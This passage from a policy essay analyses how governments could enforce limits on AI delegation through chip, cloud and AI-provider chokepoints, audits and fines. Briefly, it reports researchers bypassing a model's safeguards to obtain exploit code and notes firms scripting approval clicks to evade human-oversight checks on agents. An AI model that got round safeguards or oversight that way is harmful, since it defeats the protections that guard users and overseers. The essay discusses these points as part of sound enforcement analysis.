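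Some critics of limits on computing power expect a similar effect. They think AI developers who can't get more chips would put more effort into software that needs fewer of them. Chips, like beer, are bulky and hard to hide, while a better training method fits on a memory stick. If the critics are right, a limit on chips would speed up the research that makes the limit obsolete.

The comparison has some force, but distillers already knew how to make whiskey, while AI developers would have to discover better methods. Developers also have strong reasons to look for those methods today, since computing is one of their largest costs. A limit would probably move some talented people from building bigger models to making small ones better, though nobody knows how much faster progress would be. Progress might even slow if researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work. But a new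 method, unlike a smuggled bottle, can spread to everyone once someone publishes or steals it. The research ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent that.

For everyday delegation, the more likely shift is towards privacy. A firm that fears an inspection of its AI provider's logs could move the work to a freely available model on its own computer. That model might be less capable but would be good enough to reject job applicants or approve refunds. Tougher monitoring of providers could therefore move violations to where enforcers can't see them, without reducing them much.

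### How far firms resemble bootleggers

In some ways a limit on delegation would be easier to enforce than Prohibition. Anyone can make alcohol at home from fruit and sugar, but only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Firms also keep accounts, pay taxes and have assets to lose. An insurance company, for example, can't easily give up its licence and customers and start again elsewhere, as a bootlegger could after abandoning a still.

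Prohibition worked well against large, visible businesses. In 1916 the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had none, according to Blocker. The number of distilleries fell by 85%, and most of the survivors made little except industrial alcohol. Supply moved to small domestic producers and smugglers. A limit on delegation could change what large companies do even if it failed against everyone else. That would matter more for AI than it did for alcohol, because the political influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues belongs mainly to large companies and states.

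Other differences make limits on AI delegation harder to enforce than Prohibition. Agents could test a drink for 0.5% alcohol, but no instrument measures how much human judgement went into a decision to fire someone. A program that handles refunds can also serve a thousand firms at almost no extra cost, whereas a bottle can be drunk only once. As with alcohol, satisfied users will not complain to the police.

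Competition is probably the most important difference between Prohibition and a limit on AI delegation. A sober person lost nothing when the neighbours drank, and may even have done better at work. Prohibition had to overcome people's wish to drink, but a limit on delegation would also have to protect compliant firms from being undercut by cheats, so cheating could spread faster than it did in the 1920s. Competition would also give enforcers allies that Prohibition agents lacked, because a firm losing business to a cheat would have good reason to report it.

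Narrower bans have a better record. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that partial prohibitions have since produced substantial health benefits with little enforcement and acceptable social harm. In a second commentary on Pollack and Reuter, *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, Vanda Felbab-Brown suggests the police should concentrate on the most dangerous traffickers, such as those who are very violent or able to corrupt the state, and worry less about the total supply of drugs. An AI agreement along these lines would forbid governments, armies and large employers from delegating a short list of tasks to AI, and leave households alone. It would need far fewer searches, but the enforcer would spend most of its time confronting the organisations best able to resist it.

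## Enforcing through chip makers, cloud companies and AI providers

Prohibition worked best against large businesses, so a government could try regulating the few companies that supply AI chips, cloud computing and models, rather than end users. A stage of supply is called a chokepoint when it has so few firms that controlling them controls everyone downstream.

### How few suppliers there are

The chip supply chain is narrowest at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

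There are more suppliers further down the supply chain, though five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google took just over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated late that year that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received about 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. China has its own cloud companies and AI developers, so American control over cloud services and AI models is far from global.

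| Layer | Main firms | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Which factories have its machines | New machines, repairs |
| Fabrication and memory | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Who orders chips and how many | Production for a customer |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | The first buyer, perhaps the chip's rough location | Sales and software updates |
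| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, smaller specialists | Who pays, for how many chips and how long | Access to rented chips |
| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Requests, answers and agents' actions | Accounts, types of request, agents' tools |

Where the AI supply chain has the fewest firms, those firms know the least about how people use AI. ASML can keep a country from making advanced chips, but it can't see whether someone is using AI to dismiss a worker or check spelling. An AI provider can read a request to assess a driver, but it has to find that request among those of hundreds of millions of users.

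### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Neither the signal nor the reply can travel faster than the speed of light, $c$, so if the reply arrives a time $t$ after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most $d = ct/2$ away. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

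The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, and not enough to identify a building.

Chip makers long doubted in public that tracking would work. In March 2026 their American trade group called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An enforcer that relies on suppliers for technical advice has to expect that they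 may publicly question requirements they believe they can meet.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets American officials check the identity and location of chips during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. That is about 0.5% of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and named no penalty for refusing.

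In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version also listed "periodic" inspections as one option, without saying that they must be unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips back in time for it.

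### Knowing who rents the chips

Tracking doesn't show who uses a chip, because a company can rent one in another country. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do. A government would set a compute threshold. Cloud companies would verify who is behind any account above it, keep records, report high-risk customers, and cut them off if the government told them to.

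*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can do much of this without reading customers' data. They already know who pays, which chips a customer uses and for how long, and the pattern of activity can help them tell training from inference. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies or use shell companies to hide its identity, so somebody would have to combine the cloud companies' records.

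In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them. The customer checks that have taken effect since then come mainly through export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made screening of remote users a condition of certain chip exports to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, applicants must also vouch for how cloud companies will use the chips, including who may receive models trained on them.

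Renting chips was harder to control because the department didn't treat cloud services as exports. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to give it authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill was still before Congress in late July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule anyway on 16 November, to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

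These checks concern where a customer comes from and, in some cases, whether it is training a model. The courier company is local and might rent one chip for an hour a day, so it would pass any nationality check and fall below any threshold meant for training runs.

### What AI providers can see and block

AI providers are the only suppliers that can see what users delegate to AI. The large ones already scan conversations for forbidden uses and close accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had, since February 2024, disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic requires Claude Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of this monitoring is company policy and looks for misuse such as cyberattacks and fraud.

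Suppose the courier company sends its provider 300 drivers' files an hour and asks which accounts to close. That pattern suggests nobody is reading the files, but the provider can't see what happens to the answers, and three managers may be studying each one. The company could also ask only for a summary of each driver's late deliveries and let a ten-line program close the accounts, in which case no single request would look like a dismissal.

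Providers could restrict agents more directly, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent sends a dismissal letter or pays a refund. That would help with honest firms that had not thought about oversight. But a firm that wanted to evade the requirement could write a script to press the approval button, and a firm that built its own agent could leave out the approval step.

Blocking requests also stops legitimate work. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error and make the filters harder to trick. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and expected users to find it frustrating. Filters for delegation with a similar margin might block a manager who had made her own decision and wanted help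 with a letter.

### What happened when banks became the police

Banks have done this kind of work for decades. In the United States, they must identify customers, monitor transactions, and report suspicious ones of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Software flags an unusual payment, an analyst reviews it, and the bank normally has 30 days to file a report, which it must keep secret from the customer. Investigators can then search the reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, along with 20.8 million routine reports on large cash transactions.

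Governments recover very little criminal money in return. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimated that the worldwide system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. Other estimates are a little higher. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of laundered money, and Europol found in 2016 that EU countries finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

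All these percentages are a fairly well-known amount of seized money divided by a poor guess at total criminal income. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that nobody has the evidence to judge the system properly. Recovery is also a narrow measure of success, because bank records help solve crimes and some people may never commit a crime if they can't spend the proceeds. Pol roughly estimated criminal proceeds at $3 trillion and compliance costs at $300 billion, so the controls would have to prevent a tenth of the proceeds to pay for themselves in money alone. That seems a lot to ask, although preventing crime is worth more than the money involved.

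Banks' incentives explain much of the waste. Suppose a bank thinks there is a chance $q$ that a payment is criminal. If filing a report costs $c$ and failing to report a crime brings an expected fine of $F$, the bank will report whenever $qF > c$, or $q > c/F$. With a $100 report and a $1 million fine, it will report any payment with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how larger fines can therefore make reports less useful, by making the important ones harder to find. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. This low rate suggests that many reports weren't useful, though it doesn't prove it.

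Small fines, by contrast, can give companies too little reason to monitor. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. The bank had apparently put cutting costs ahead of catching money launderers.

Banks can also avoid the risk by dropping customers. If an account earns a bank $200 a year and costs $500 to check, the bank will close it even if the owner is honest. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) found that these closures mostly affect small firms that send migrants' money home, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business. The number of banks worldwide that handle payments for banks in other countries fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

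An AI provider liable for its customers' unsanctioned automation would face the same choices as a bank. It would probably report far too many firms and refuse to serve small recruitment agencies or courier companies whose business looked risky. It would also have less evidence than a bank, because a payment has a recorded amount, sender and recipient, and human judgement leaves no comparable record.

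### Hubs that can watch and exclude

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why governments value such companies for reasons unrelated to crime. Many international networks depend on a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can collect information that passes through it (which they call the panopticon effect) and shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect).

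Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks built to carry payment messages between thousands of them. Governments later used it to gather intelligence and impose sanctions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

To use its control over a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States used internet companies extensively for surveillance but much less to shut others out, partly because it lacked the domestic institutions to do so. They also expect other states to build their own networks once they see the danger. The American government has authority over most of the large AI providers and cloud companies, and its export rules can reach many chip factories abroad. An agreement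 enforced through these hubs would give the United States power over other members that they couldn't easily exert in return.

Governments can also pressure hubs without passing a law. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. Some of the targets deserved investigation. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, for example, paid $1.2 million to settle a case in 2014. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchants that included lawful payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble.

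The number of accounts closed because of the operation is disputed. An internal Justice Department review in 2015 found no evidence that its lawyers had improperly targeted lawful lenders. The regulator had withdrawn the list by then, and the department declared the operation over in 2017. In the meantime, lawful businesses had little protection, because a lender whose bank quietly dropped it had no government decision to appeal. An AI regulator could likewise discourage lawful delegation just by telling a handful of providers that it is risky.

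### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States tried to cut off access to AI models through their provider in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

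The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

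The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly applies to someone who types a question and receives an answer, because the model never leaves the company's servers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, found the authority plausible on its face but also questioned whether remote use counts as an export.

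The dispute began when Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

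The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial, whereas Anthropic says the controls were lifted. Mythos 5 had at first returned only to some American organisations.

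Central control was extremely fast. After one letter, Anthropic withdrew a product it said was available to hundreds of millions of people, without any on-site inspection. But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. According to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), British customers lost access, which led a British minister to raise the question of technological sovereignty.

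The suspension would have done almost nothing to limit delegation. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and new sessions in its own products switched to an older model or one the user had chosen. A courier company could have kept using a model to close accounts that evening. To stop the company, the government would have had to forbid that type of use at every provider, and each provider would have had to recognise it.

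The procedure sets a worrying precedent for an enforcer with such powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored a supposedly voluntary process for showing new models to the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important models, prompt reports of misuse, and computing power for their tests. The letter can't explain all of these commitments, because some continued existing cooperation. Still, the episode looks much like Farrell and Newman's two effects working together, with the power to exclude helping the government obtain information.

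### Exchanging inspectors for gatekeepers

Models with public weights and chips that people already own would weaken all these controls. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that models with public weights were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and no provider can cut off a firm that has downloaded one. Old chips keep working for years, including those whose owners nobody has traced. Supplier controls therefore have the most effect on work that needs the newest models or huge amounts of computing. They would have less effect on scoring drivers, which needs neither.

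For users, relying on suppliers means less surveillance by the state and more by companies. The courier company might never meet an inspector, but its AI provider would scan its drivers' files, probably with another AI system. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider that searches its own logs needs no warrant. But if the law forced it to search, a court might treat it as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court took that view of railways that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules.

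The largest suppliers would also gain protection from competitors. A monitoring department that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a provider with $20 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. The gap is smaller in banking. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it studied and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

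A government that depends on a few suppliers may find it hard to discipline them. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign in 2025, with White House support, that removed an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe press reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

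AI providers have a further conflict of interest, because they earn money from the delegation they would be policing. Weak penalties would give them little reason to find violations, while heavy ones would lead them to over-report, as banks do. In practice, they would also decide which other businesses could automate, an odd power to give companies whose political influence was one reason for the limits.

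Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses verification technology, because the technology could otherwise centralise information and power. This safeguard suits rare decisions, such as shutting down a data centre, better than millions of decisions about accounts. For everyday delegation, it would be safer for providers to keep records than to judge violations. They could keep a firm's logs for a limited time and release them only to an inspector with a warrant for that firm. The enforcer could not then search everyone at once, and would still need another way to decide which firms to investigate.

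## Deterring violations with few audits and heavy penalties

An enforcer that can't search every firm can audit a few and punish violators so heavily that other firms decide not to risk breaking the rules. The economist Gary Becker set out this logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh their expected gains against their expected losses.

### Becker's condition

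Suppose a firm gains $g$ a year from unsanctioned automation, the detection probability is $p$, and the fine is $F$. On average the violation earns the firm $g - pF$ a year, so it doesn't pay when

$$pF > g.$$

Only the product of $p$ and $F$ matters here. If the enforcer halves the number of audits and doubles the fine, the firm's expected loss stays the same. Audits use up inspectors' time, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the state, so the enforcer can seemingly deter violations with the least work by auditing very rarely and setting an enormous fine. But Becker noted that offenders were widely believed to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment. In his model, that would be true only of people who like taking risks.

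Suppose the courier company gains $2 million a year by letting software close drivers' accounts. The enforcer audits 1% of firms a year and proves half of the violations it audits, so the company has a 0.5% chance of being caught each year. To deter the company, the fine must exceed $2 million divided by 0.005, or $400 million.

If the company is worth only $50 million, its owners can lose no more than that, so the detection probability has to rise to 4% and the audit rate to 8%. Across 6 million firms, that means 480,000 audits a year instead of 60,000. At $20,000 per audit, the annual cost rises from $1.2 billion to $9.6 billion, which is not far below the recent annual budget of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

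In general, the audit rate must be at least $g/(sW)$, where $s$ is the share of audited violations that the enforcer proves and $W$ is what the firm is worth. If the company were worth less than $4 million, even yearly audits would not deter it, because it would escape punishment half the time and lose too little when caught.

### Inspectors who react to cheating

In Becker's condition, the audit rate is fixed, but an enforcer may change it in response to what firms do. When no firm cheats, audits waste money, so the enforcer has a reason to stop them, but then firms start cheating. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Its equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

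Let $a$ be the audit rate, $v$ the share of firms that cheat, $c$ the cost of an audit, and $B$ what proving a violation is worth to the enforcer. Firms are indifferent when $asF = g$, and the enforcer is indifferent when $vsB = c$. Therefore

$$a = \frac{g}{sF}, \qquad v = \frac{c}{sB}.$$

If an audit costs $20,000 and a proven violation is worth $400,000 to the enforcer, 10% of firms cheat. That is above the 6% at which compliance broke down among the couriers in the earlier example.

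The fine doesn't appear in the formula for $v$. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to argue that heavier penalties reduce policing and leave the amount of crime unchanged. If the courier company could pay a $100 million fine, the enforcer would audit 4% of firms instead of 8%, and 10% would still cheat. The result depends on the enforcer gaining nothing from the fine. An enforcer that kept the fines would audit more eagerly as they rose, but it would have the same financial interest as police who keep forfeited property. Real firms and inspectors don't calculate this precisely. Still, the model gives a good reason to spend money on making audits cheaper and more conclusive, since both reduce cheating.

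The outcome changes if the enforcer announces its policy first and sticks to it, as the mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s. If the enforcer commits to auditing 8.1% of firms, every firm does better by complying, and cheating falls from 10% to zero with hardly any extra audits.

The promise to audit is hard to keep, because a year of 486,000 audits that find only honest firms looks like waste, and a finance ministry would be tempted to cut the funding. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a way to hold the inspector to its audit rate, designed for a network in which strangers' computers run AI models for paying users. The network publishes its audit rate and logs a receipt for every job. A public random number appears only after the logging deadline. A formula turns the receipt and the random number into a value between 0 and 1, and the network audits the job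 if that value is below the published rate. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly audit fewer jobs or single out workers it dislikes.

A government could select firms for audit in the same way, from a list of tax numbers. This would also make selective prosecution harder. The draw would determine which firms are audited but not how thoroughly, so an enforcer short of money could still keep its promise while doing poor audits.

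### What deters people in practice

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the research, found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. It found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. Severity does have some effect. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) estimated that California's threat of 25 years to life for a third serious conviction cut felony arrests by roughly 17–20% among people who already had two, but the prison places this required were very expensive.

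Most of this research concerns street crime. Tax evasion is a closer comparison, because a company with lawyers who read the statute may respond more to a large fine than a burglar does to a long sentence.

The best experiment on whether audits deter tax evasion is described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The Danish tax authority chose more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half of them, and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people letters warning them of a possible audit. People hid about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Past audits and warning letters both made people report more of the second kind of income, but had no effect on the first, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

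Overall evasion in Denmark was therefore low more because third parties report about 95% of income than because people feared audits or were unusually honest. Audits don't detect all evasion, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income is probably higher than the audits found.

The pattern is the same in the United States. The IRS had examined 0.40% of individual returns and 0.66% of corporate returns for tax years 2014 to 2022, according to its *Data Book* for the 2024 fiscal year. The civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. Even if every audit uncovered every fraud, hiding a dollar of tax would cost less than one cent on average, so by Becker's condition nearly everyone should cheat. Yet the IRS projects that taxpayers paid about 85% of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. The remaining $696 billion is the gross tax gap, of which the agency expected to collect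 $90 billion through late payments and enforcement.

The audit rate understates the risk of being caught because computers compare each return with reports from employers and banks. The IRS estimates that people misreport 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and 55% of income subject to little or no reporting.

For AI delegation, the nearest equivalent of an employer's wage report would be a report from the software supplier listing each client and how many people the product had scored for it. If the courier company declared no scoring system but its supplier reported 40,000 scores, a computer could spot the mismatch without an audit. This would work for bought software, provided that suppliers feared the enforcer more than losing customers. If a firm ran its own model, no supplier would report its scores, just as no employer reports the income of a plumber paid in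 cash.

### Why enormous fines fail

Owners can arrange to be unable to pay a heavy fine. A parent company could move its automated decisions into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, let the subsidiary go bankrupt when the fine arrives, and set up another. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care to avoid it.

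Courts may also refuse to impose the penalty. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States in 1994 with $357,144 in cash that he hadn't declared, and the law required him to forfeit all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that full forfeiture would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence involving lawful money. The $400 million fine in the example is 200 times the firm's yearly gain and would invite the same objection. Judges and juries can also demand stronger proof when the penalty is heavy. James Andreoni showed in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that raising penalties can encourage crime if it makes convictions rarer.

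False positives become ruinous when a single penalty can close a firm. If the enforcer makes 480,000 audits, 95% of the firms are compliant, and it wrongly convicts 1% of those, it will destroy 4,560 honest firms a year. Errors also weaken deterrence, because a firm that might lose everything anyway gains less by complying. If $e$ is the chance that an audit wrongly convicts a compliant firm, the condition becomes

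$$a(s-e)F > g.$$

With an error rate of 5%, the audit rate in the example has to rise from 8% to about 8.9%.

The Arthur Andersen case shows how little a successful appeal can help a firm after a conviction. The accounting firm had about 85,000 employees worldwide when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. It gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist.

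Finally, gains from delegation could grow faster than fines. If the courier company's gain doubled every year while its worth stayed at $50 million, the audit rate needed to deter it would go from 8% to 64% in three years. A legislature could set the fine as a multiple of the gain, but the enforcer would then have to estimate what the company saved by delegating, and the fine still couldn't exceed what the company is worth.

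### Whom the EU's fines would deter

The European Union's AI Act has some of the largest fines of any AI law. It treats software used to dismiss workers or monitor their performance as high-risk and requires humans to oversee it.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
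| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a large company the limit is whichever amount is higher, but for small and medium-sized ones it is whichever is lower. A logistics group with a turnover of €10 billion that gains €2 million a year by skipping human oversight could face a fine of €300 million. Auditing about 1.3% of such groups each year would therefore satisfy Becker's condition if half of the violations were proved. A small courier company with a turnover of €40 million and the same gain would face at most €1.2 million, so it would still profit if the authorities caught it every year.

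The Act's fines alone can't deter small firms whose savings are a large share of turnover, though sparing small firms from ruin is a reasonable aim. Authorities can also order a firm to stop using a system, which takes away the future gain.

The AI Act's enforcement record is too short to show whether large companies take the threat of fines seriously. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the fines for breaking them in August 2025, but many member states missed the August deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. At the start of 2026, no fine for breaking the bans had been made public. The European Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and the high-risk duties, which would cover the courier company, don't yet apply. Fines under the GDPR suggest that authorities will stay well below the maximum. The largest, €1.2 billion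 against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover, although the law allowed up to 4%.

### Raising the stakes without raising the fine

Personal liability allows courts to punish people who could otherwise escape a penalty because their company is bankrupt. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could require a director to certify that people, rather than an AI system, really decide which employees to dismiss. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the director knew the certification was false, and the company might blame the manager who approved the dismissals.

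Taking away a licence works on businesses that need one, such as banks, insurers and hauliers. The owners can't escape by starting a new company, because the regulator can refuse it a licence too. The threat is less believable against a large hospital, since closing it would harm patients more than managers.

Leniency makes violations cheaper to find. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an enforcer can charge violators who confess slightly less than the average fine they would expect if they stayed silent. In the running example, that expected fine is $2 million, or 4% of $50 million. Confessing is then a little cheaper than hiding, deterrence hardly changes, and the enforcer saves the cost of an investigation. American antitrust law goes further and gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses.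 Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that discoveries of cartels rose after the government strengthened this offer in 1993 and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if fewer cartels were forming. Leniency suits cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A firm that automates alone has no such partner, though it might worry that its software supplier will report it.

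Choosing audits by risk makes better use of a small budget. About 20,000 American firms have 500 or more employees, so auditing 8% of them each year would take 1,600 audits. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), Boning, Hendren and colleagues estimated that another dollar spent auditing Americans in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. Much of that money arrives in later years, because audited people report more income.

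The enforcer can also decide how often to audit a firm based on its record. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington modelled a regulator that audits most firms rarely but moves any violator into a group that it audits often, until the firm earns its way back by complying. The prospect of years of frequent audits is a further penalty, which helps deter violations when the law limits fines.

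Risk scores can be unfair even when nobody intends it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't record race. A score can also miss a new kind of cheating, which is a good reason to choose some audits at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends combining targeted and random audits to check whether people at AI companies still understand the research that AI systems do for them. Auditors would pick some work because it is important or because automated measures suggest that nobody reviewed it, and some at random to track trends.

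The number of random checks an auditor needs depends on how common failures are. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to examine $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-r)$ cases, where $r$ is the share that fail. If 5% of the courier company's account closures had gone unreviewed, 59 files would be enough. If the share were 1%, the auditor would need 299.

### Auditing the AI companies' own logs

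A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so an enforcer could audit all of them continuously. Deterrence would then depend on how many violations the auditors could prove.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed such an audit to slow AI development. They want companies to shift computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In a blog post the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research) by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

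The audit has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, who started it, and the model and data involved.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, partly with AI classifiers. It also estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. A random draw selects these projects in proportion to the computing power they used.
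4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

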